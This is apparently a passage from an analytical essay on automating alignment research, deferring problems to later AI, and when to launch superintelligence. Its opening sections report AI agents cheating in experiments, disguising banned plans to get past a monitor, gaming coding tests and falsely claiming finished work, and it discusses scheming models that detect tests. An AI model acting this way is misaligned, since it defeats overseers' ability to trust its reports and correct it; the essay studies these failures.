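A test can also be too weak to reveal side effects. The researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their check could miss a drop of about 11 points. Scores for following instructions fell with all ten reported methods, and by about 10 to 12 points with five of them.

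The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a better score by chance, which one agent described as "just a lottery". Other agents disguised banned plans to get them past the monitor. The researchers caught these attempts partly because the agents wrote about them in their reasoning, which later models may not do.

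The study also tried one step of the successor plan. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, before most of its safety training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions. The best used only about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released.

That is an impressive result for one small step, but it covered only the same ten problems, and Claude Sonnet 5 chose the winner using the same kind of test that produced the 65%. The researchers did not check whether the improvement would persist after extensive further training on other tasks.

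### Research that looks right and is wrong

Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could fail even if no AI tries to sabotage it. They worry that the research could convince everyone that an unsafe system is safe. They set aside the case where researchers know they have found no solution, since a company could then stop.

They start from tasks that have no clear rule for success and that people judge unreliably. Saying whether a photograph contains a bus also has no clear rule, but it is easy to judge. For an example of unreliable judgement, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the ether, and they gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905.

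Alignment research requires many such judgements because nobody can safely give a powerful AI the chance to cause a disaster and see what it does. Companies have to study substitutes, such as how honestly the AI answers test questions or how a weaker model behaves, and then decide how much these reveal about what the powerful AI would do given that chance.

The way companies train AI could make mistakes in these judgements harder to find. If people reward research that looks correct to them, training removes the errors they notice and leaves the ones they miss. Suppose a model's research contains 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 95% of the obvious errors but only 20% of the subtle ones. They catch 80 errors and miss 20. If training then reduces each kind of error by the percentage that reviewers caught, the next batch contains 4 obvious errors and 16 subtle ones.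 The reviewers catch about 7 and miss about 13. They now see less than a tenth as many errors as before, but the number they miss has fallen by only about a third.

In the online discussion of Leike's original post, *A minimal viable product for alignment*, someone similarly objected that selecting research that looks promising to a human reviewer also rewards whatever makes bad research look promising.

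AI may also make mistakes that people don't think to look for. An agent testing whether another model is scheming might name a file "scheming_test.py", and the model would then know it was being tested. A human researcher probably wouldn't do this, so a reviewer might not check the file names. AI can also produce far more research than people have time to read carefully, and some of its arguments may be too complex for anyone to follow.

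### Ten papers with one shared assumption

Studies can each be sound and still be misleading when taken together. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each find evidence that a new model is not scheming. If all ten rely on the same mistaken theory of how models behave, they may all be wrong for the same reason, as in a common-cause failure in machinery.

Suppose that, before any studies, the estimated chance that a model is scheming is 20%. A safe model passes every study, and a scheming model has a 50% chance of passing each one. If ten studies are independent, a scheming model has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing them all. After a model passes all ten, the chance that it is scheming is about 1 in 4,100.

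Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the studies share a false assumption, and that a scheming model would then pass all of them. A scheming model now has about a 10.1% chance of passing all ten:

0.9 × (1/1,024) + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.101

After ten passes, the chance that the model is scheming is:

(0.2 × 0.101) / (0.2 × 0.101 + 0.8) ≈ 2.5%

That is one in 40, about a hundred times higher than the first answer. Another 90 studies of the same kind would barely change it, but a single study that did not depend on the assumption would halve it, if a scheming model also had a 50% chance of passing that study.

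Copies of one AI model are likely to share assumptions because they have the same training and the same weaknesses. The August experiment gives some evidence of this. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods the agents proposed used the same published technique. The agents could read one another's results, which probably made their methods more alike, but research teams in a real company would share results too.

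Human researchers also share biases and often follow the same fashions. Using several AI models from different developers would help somewhat, although many of them learn from similar data. Engineers have methods for mapping how pieces of evidence depend on one another, and Bowkis and colleagues suggest adapting these. However, people can only map the shared assumptions they have noticed.

### When a mistake is costly

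Scientists correct many of their errors because they can try again. The belief in the ether, for example, did little harm while it lasted. But if a safety assessment of a powerful AI is too optimistic, the company may release the system before anyone discovers the mistake. Engineers could learn from plane crashes because society survived them, but society may not survive the failure of a powerful AI.

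Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* offers a partial answer. The bumpers are safeguards, named after the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. Even if nobody can reliably build an aligned system on the first attempt, developers may be able to detect a misaligned one and correct it. This would restore some of the feedback that other sciences have. But it works only if the misalignment becomes apparent while people can still correct it, and the safeguards also need research that people can trust.

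Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to train AI for tasks whose results people judge poorly. One is to train it on similar tasks with known answers and hope that the skill carries over. The other is to divide a hard judgement into easier ones, for instance by having two AI systems debate a claim until they narrow their disagreement to a point that a person can check. Neither yet solves the problem of shared assumptions. A debate can test each step of a logical argument, but a safety assessment has to combine many uncertain findings that depend on one another.

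### How much the replies achieve

Defenders of the plan can point out that human research is full of errors too, and that the fair comparison is with what people would produce in the same time without AI, which might be very little. Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research has these problems but expect them to be worse with AI. Their reasons are plausible, but they have no measurements comparing undetected errors in human and AI research. They do cite figures on visible errors. When a coding task was impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time. These failures are fairly easy to catch, so the figures show a real incentive to look successful but don't measure how often AI fools an expert.

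Another reply is that checking work is usually easier than producing it. Leike argued in a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours that this is also true of alignment research. The April experiment partly supports him, because the researchers needed much less time to understand and verify the agents' methods than they would have needed to invent them. But those methods had a numerical score, and the agents still found unexpected ways to cheat.

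The August experiment does not contradict the Institute's argument, because Chen and colleagues chose its tasks to avoid the problem. In the blog version of their study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, they explain that a benchmark, "not a fallible human", decides whether a method works. But people still had to choose the benchmarks, and the trial with a single benchmark shows how badly a poor choice can mislead.

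Unidentified hazards are therefore the hardest case for this kind of automation. Chen and colleagues note that new or rare failures may have no benchmark, and so no score for the agents to improve. They suggest training a model to predict such failures. Researchers could give it information about one generation of AI, ask what would go wrong in the next, and compare its predictions with what happened. This seems worth trying, but it could easily miss a failure unlike any in earlier generations.

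Carlsmith adds that AI companies have commercial reasons to solve the problem of judging difficult work, since they want AI to do well at business strategy and medical research too. That should help, but customers can recover from a bad business plan, so they may accept reliability that would be far too low for a safety assessment.

### What would change each side's mind

Experiments could test much of this disagreement. Bowkis and colleagues propose having one team use AI to hide errors in a set of research papers and another team use AI to try to find them. They also suggest giving non-experts an AI and a research question that experts have settled since the AI's training ended. If the non-experts usually reached the right conclusion, and could tell when they had not, critics would have much less reason to think that people cannot supervise this research.

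If a team found all 300 hidden errors, then by the rule of three it would probably miss fewer than 1% of similar errors. The result would be weaker evidence about errors that training had selected because people overlook them, so the hidden errors should include some that had already fooled expert reviewers.

Supporters should become more doubtful if such errors often get through, especially when several AI reviewers have agreed the work was sound. They should also worry if methods that passed every test stop working after further training, or if a safety assessment that experts had accepted turns out to be badly wrong.

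Good behaviour by today's models should not by itself persuade critics. Leike said in January 2026 that researchers were still doing alignment "on easy mode" because models were not yet superhuman. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher at the Astera Institute, told Transformer that good behaviour in a chatbot is very little evidence of how a more capable system would behave when working independently. When Transformer asked researchers how they decide whether a model is ready to do alignment research, they knew of no public test and no agreed standard.

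### Whether capability should come first

The August experiment weakens the argument that companies should build more capable AI as quickly as possible so that it can do better alignment research. Existing models can already do a lot of useful work on well-defined problems, so a company can start now. The agents lacked good tests for problems that are hard to define, and a more capable model would need those tests at least as much.

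A stronger argument for pressing ahead is that if other companies are going to build more capable AI anyway, a company that stops may lose the chance to influence how safe that AI is. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, told Transformer that if progress speeds up, "you don't have better options" than automated alignment research. A lack of better options is a good reason to do the research, but it doesn't make safety assessments more reliable.

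The plan also depends on timing. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability because feedback on alignment is harder to get. Their agents could test a method in half an hour, but some failures may appear only after an AI has worked on its own for days. Suppose a company can build a new model every two months but needs six months to assess one properly. After a year, it will have built six models and assessed two. It can keep to the plan only by building more slowly. Otherwise, it will be checking new models with earlier ones that nobody has properly assessed.

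Carlsmith strongly supports automating alignment research but still considers it extremely important to hold back AI capabilities, because rushing the research while AI is rapidly improving itself would be very dangerous even if the AI systems were excellent researchers. Carlsmith also recognises that companies could use the plan to excuse reckless development, and that expecting help from AI could make people complacent, much as the promise of carbon removal may have weakened efforts to cut emissions.

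The plan can justify building a slightly more capable system when there is strong evidence that the system will be safe, and when that evidence does not all rest on one model or theory. It can't justify committing to the whole series of systems in advance, because the evidence for the later steps does not exist yet. A company that follows the plan therefore has to be willing to stop at any step, which would be easier under shared capability limits like those OpenAI has proposed.

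## Which problems can be left to later AI

If automated alignment research succeeds, people will have trustworthy AI that is far more capable than they are, and it may seem sensible to leave other hard problems to it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) sets out the argument for doing so but rejects much of it. The argument is that misaligned superintelligence would take over, making any other preparation useless, while people could use aligned superintelligence to solve their remaining problems, so alignment is the only problem worth working on now.

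But companies are building more capable AI every year, so people who postpone preparing for its effects are also deferring a risk.

MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some problems can be left to later AI. Suppose a team of chemists finds two promising drug candidates a year, and an AI arriving in four years will find 200 a year. Hiring a second team today would add eight candidates by then, which the AI could match in about two weeks. The second team would mainly help patients who need treatment before the AI arrives. MacAskill and Moorhouse also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which they expect to come late in a period of rapid progress. They would still like a few people to become experts in it, because it could affect other problems.

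### When waiting fails

Some problems will arrive before the AI that could solve them. For example, a group of officials or executives might use moderately advanced AI to seize control of a country. A later superintelligence could not easily restore the balance of power, because the same group would control it. People can sometimes postpone the activity that causes a problem until more capable AI can help. Governments could agree, for instance, not to send probes to settle other star systems until superintelligence has helped them work out fair rules.

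The best chance to deal with some other problems comes well before they arise. Countries are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and a ban will be harder to negotiate once several countries have large drone armies. The last major treaty on outer space has lasted almost 60 years with little change, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expected important new space agreements by about 2027.

Institutions may also be too slow. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could produce a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years. At ten times the speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days, but the people managing it would not have thought any faster. In 2020, American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer–BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because they have to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.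 Even with better advice from an AI, regulators would still have to wait out the notice period unless someone had already changed the rule.

Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will hold power. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the resources that superintelligence makes available to a 20% chance of controlling everything, since 20% would already make a country extraordinarily rich. Once one of them has won, it no longer has that reason to share. The winner could also break its promise, so a deal would need some way to bind both sides before either gained a decisive lead.

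Finally, the people who need help from AI may not get it. Superintelligence might advise only a few company leaders, while procurement rules or privacy concerns prevent a government from using it. Politicians might ignore advice they dislike, or prefer an AI that flatters them. Officials can reduce these problems by arranging secure access in advance, and researchers can help by collecting the data an AI will need and writing standards for how it should give advice.

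### Four problems compared

These tests often divide a problem into parts that can wait and parts that cannot:

| Problem | What can wait | What should start now | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug discovery | Searching for candidate drugs by hand | Expanding the capacity to run trials | AI should speed up the search much more than the trials |
| Engineered pandemics | Designing treatments for particular germs that nobody has made yet | Monitoring for new germs, stockpiling protective equipment and installing germ-killing ultraviolet lights | AI may help attackers before it helps defenders, and equipment takes time to make and install |
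| Space resources | Detailed rules for settling other stars | Basic rules on ownership, and an agreement to delay settlement | The first to arrive may gain a permanent advantage |
| Moral status of AI systems | A full theory of consciousness | Interim rules on how companies may create and treat such systems | Businesses will come to depend on whatever treatment the law allows |

Drug discovery is the best problem to leave to later AI, but promising molecules still have to go through trials, and observing a drug's effects over five years takes five years, however capable the AI is. If AI finds 100 times as many promising molecules and the number of trial places stays the same, most of those molecules will not be tested in people.

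Engineered pandemics are a poor candidate for leaving to later AI because the danger may come before AI that could help. Much of the protection is also general, since protective masks and ultraviolet lights can reduce the spread of many airborne germs, including ones nobody has identified.

For space governance, timing could matter more than the quality of the rules. An imperfect treaty that delays settlement would let later AI help improve the rules, but even excellent advice from that AI would be of little use if one country had already claimed everything of value.

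Philosophers have not agreed on what makes anything conscious, so the moral status of AI seems like a question to leave to wiser future AI, but commercial pressure could corrupt that AI's advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect companies to build AI companions that act as if they have feelings, because customers want them, and to train AI systems to deny having morally relevant feelings, because that is convenient for the systems' owners. In either case, the system's answer would be poor evidence about whether it can suffer. Setting rules on AI's moral status early has risks too, since giving AI systems more freedom could make it easier for misaligned ones to take over. A modest first step would be to fund researchers who don't work for the companies and to require companies to keep records of how they train AI to talk about its feelings.

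### Lives lost while the benefits wait

Most of the preparation in the table could go ahead without slowing AI down. Postponing AI itself is much more harmful if AI would save lives. In the earlier cost model, the lives lost to the delay would be part of the cost of acting now.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and that superintelligence might prevent most of these deaths by curing disease and ageing. He compares launching it to having risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal.

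In his simplest model, people alive today have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, they would have about 1,400. Let x be the chance that launching it kills everyone. Launching now then gives people more years on average than never launching if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds whenever x is below about 97%.

That figure is easy to misuse because it compares launching today with never launching, when the real alternative is usually to launch later. It is also an average, so in the model a 97% chance that everyone dies counts the same as a certainty that 97% of people die, which hardly anyone would accept as a policy.

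Bostrom therefore adds time. Suppose safety research steadily reduces the chance of catastrophe. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r the rate at which the danger falls. People alive today then gain the most years, on average, if the launch happens when the chance of catastrophe has fallen to:

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

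If the chance starts at 50%, the formula gives these results:

| Yearly reduction in the danger | Best wait | Chance of catastrophe at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |

Waiting is most useful when safety research makes steady progress. If progress is very slow, waiting achieves little, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough.

These results depend heavily on the death rate. A constant rate of 1/40 means 2.5% of people die each year, or about 200 million, more than three times the actual number. The average person may have 40 years left, but most deaths come towards the end of that time. With a rate of 1% a year, the best wait in the middle row rises from 9.4 years to about 17.

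They depend even more on whose lives count. Bostrom considers only people already alive, while Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) considers humanity's survival. In Binder's model, people should keep waiting as long as another year of safety research improves the odds of a safe launch by more than the yearly risk of some other catastrophe. Suppose the danger from AI again starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, and the risk from everything else is 0.1% a year. The best wait is then about 38 years, and the chance of catastrophe at launch is about 0.9%. If the other risks total 0.5% a year, the best wait falls to about 23 years and the chance of catastrophe at launch rises to 4.5%.

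In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) reaches a similar conclusion without a formula. Delaying AI tends to reduce the total risk if AI is dangerous compared with the other threats to humanity, and to increase it otherwise.

Bostrom's more detailed models favour moving quickly until the technology exists, then pausing for a few months or years before using it fully. He expects safety research to go fastest during that pause, because researchers can study the real system. This is plausible, but it requires a developer that can stop just when it would give up the most by stopping. Bostrom says that any leading company is only a few months ahead of its rivals.

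Some readers see *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for rushing. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom answered in the online discussion of the paper that he would not endorse its focus on existing people all things considered, but thought the implications of that focus were worth working out. He also warns that a badly designed pause could push AI development into secret or military projects, or turn into a permanent ban. The paper's calculations don't include these effects.

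### Can faster progress make the world safer?

Economists have an argument against delay that does not depend on curing ageing. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) start from the premise that the world already has dangerous technologies, so halting technological development would not make it safe. If the yearly risk never falls towards zero, a catastrophe will happen eventually.

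In one model, the chance of long-term survival is e^(−X), where X is the yearly risk added up over the whole future. Suppose humanity has to pass through a dangerous stage in which the risk is 0.2% a year. If the stage lasts 200 years, it adds 0.4 to X, and the chance of surviving it is 67%. If technology advances twice as fast and the yearly risk stays the same, the stage lasts 100 years and the chance rises to 82%.

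But the dangerous stage has to end, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that growing wealth could end it. As people get richer, they value extra income less and staying alive more, so they give up more income for safety. In the model, the yearly risk of catastrophe first rises with technology and then falls. This happens only if the value of extra income shrinks quickly enough. Otherwise, catastrophe is certain in the long run even under the best policy.

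With a current risk of 0.1% a year and growth of 2%, humanity's chance of long-term survival in the model is about 65%. Jumping ten years ahead would raise that by about 0.7 percentage points, because people would skip a decade of risk.

Three changes can weaken or reverse this result. One is that the danger may come from introducing a technology rather than from having it. Suppose ten future experiments each have a 2% chance of ending in catastrophe. The total risk is about 18% whether they take ten years or five. If rushing raises each risk to 3%, the total rises to about 26%. In a later version of the paper, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that faster growth can increase this kind of risk, but they calculate that the safest growth rate is still above zero if existing technologies pose any danger (passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy*, 2026). The abstract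 adds that the safest rate "may easily be high".

The result also assumes that everything relevant to safety speeds up together. If dangerous technology accelerates but protective measures don't, faster progress can make survival impossible, as one of the paper's examples shows. AI may create this imbalance by speeding up software and biology without speeding up treaties, drug trials or the training of inspectors.

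Finally, governments have to respond sensibly as the danger grows, and the economists don't claim that governments will. They also stress that their model is not an argument against regulating risky technology, because strict regulation is one of the main ways growth makes the modelled world safer.

A comment on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suggests that the argument fails if the peak of risk is very high, as it might be with advanced AI. A high peak alone doesn't defeat the argument, because in the model people have to pass through the peak eventually, and going slowly means spending more time at the highest risk. But the commenter also mentions spending a larger share of resources on safety without slowing growth. If that lowers the peak but takes time, there is a good reason not to hurry towards the peak.

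The gain from hurrying is also small in the economists' own example. Arriving ten years early would lose its whole benefit if it left people less prepared for superintelligence and so added 1.1% to the chance of catastrophe. The model is much better evidence against stopping technology permanently than against taking a few more years over one dangerous step.

### What if nobody can align superintelligence?

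Critics object that plans to use aligned superintelligence, or to prepare for a world that has it, assume that alignment is possible, which nobody has shown. If alignment is impossible, rules for space resources are a distraction, and the sensible policy is to prevent anyone from building superintelligence.

MacAskill and Moorhouse list takeover by AI among the main dangers, but their paper focuses on the others. Moorhouse has replied to critics that the paper's advice is conditional, and that a problem that could ruin everything does not automatically deserve all available effort. It also matters how likely the problem is and how much extra work would help. Someone who gives takeover a 60% chance should still value other preparation about two-fifths as much as someone who gives it 1%, because that preparation has a 40% chance of being useful instead of 99%. At a 90% chance of takeover, the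 value falls to about a tenth.

That is a fair answer for people deciding how to divide their time. But it doesn't support deferral, because if alignment fails, the help from later AI will never come.

### Terms for a decision to wait

When waiting is reasonable, the decision should specify what happens if the help doesn't come. Suppose a health ministry allows a company to use a new AI agent in 50 hospitals. The agent schedules operations and orders medicines. Nobody can list everything that might go wrong, but the company expects better AI to find the remaining hazards within two years. The permit could contain four terms:

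| Term | What the permit could say |
|---|---|
| Deadline | Permission ends on December 31, 2028, unless AI has found at least 90% of the faults that an outside laboratory planted in test copies of the agent. |
| Trigger for action | If the agent does something harmful and unexplained, the hospital switches it off within an hour. If a second hospital reports the same behaviour, all 50 switch it off. |
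| Funded fallback | Every hospital keeps enough trained staff to work without the agent and practises doing so every three months. Before launch, the company deposits $40 million to pay for two years of this. |
| Someone answerable | The ministry's chief safety officer signs the permit, can suspend it without the company's agreement, and reports to parliament twice a year. |

The permission should end automatically, so that protection doesn't depend on an official deciding to act. Extending it should require a vote in parliament, because a body that can move its own deadline may keep moving it, as the American nuclear regulator did with its repository date. Bostrom describes how a pause could also be extended repeatedly, with each generation finding its own reason to put off launching superintelligence. A temporary pause on AI therefore needs a deadline and a test for ending it.

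The trigger has to be sensitive without causing constant shutdowns. If each of the 50 hospitals has a 1% chance of a false alarm in a given month, there is about a 39% chance of at least one that month. A rule that stopped every agent after a single alarm would soon lose support. The chance that two or more hospitals have false alarms in the same month is about 9%, and the chance that they report the same behaviour is lower.

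Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion about launching superintelligence. In his model with safety tests, the best plan is a rule that sets the next step after each result, and it does better than any fixed launch date. He adds that tests are useful only if decision-makers let the results change what they do, and that regulators may find it difficult to write precise criteria. The ministry could reduce that difficulty by trying the rule on past incidents before it issues the permit.

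The company needs to fund the fallback in advance because it may be unable to pay once its product has failed. The $40 million is based on an assumed cost of $400,000 a year for each hospital to keep the extra staff. Practice matters as much as money, since nurses who haven't scheduled an operation by hand for two years may have forgotten how. If the company says that these costs would make the agent unprofitable, the ministry will know that the profit depended on leaving patients without a backup.

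The safety officer needs both the power to stop the agent and a reason to use it. An official who can only give advice may get the blame without being able to prevent anything. The duty should belong to the post rather than the person, because whoever signs the permit may have left by 2028.

These terms suit a hospital scheduling system because staff can switch it off and go back to the old way of working. They would help little with an agent that could copy itself to computers outside the hospitals, since switching off the 50 known copies might not stop it. The ministry should postpone using an agent like that until someone shows that the hospitals can contain it.
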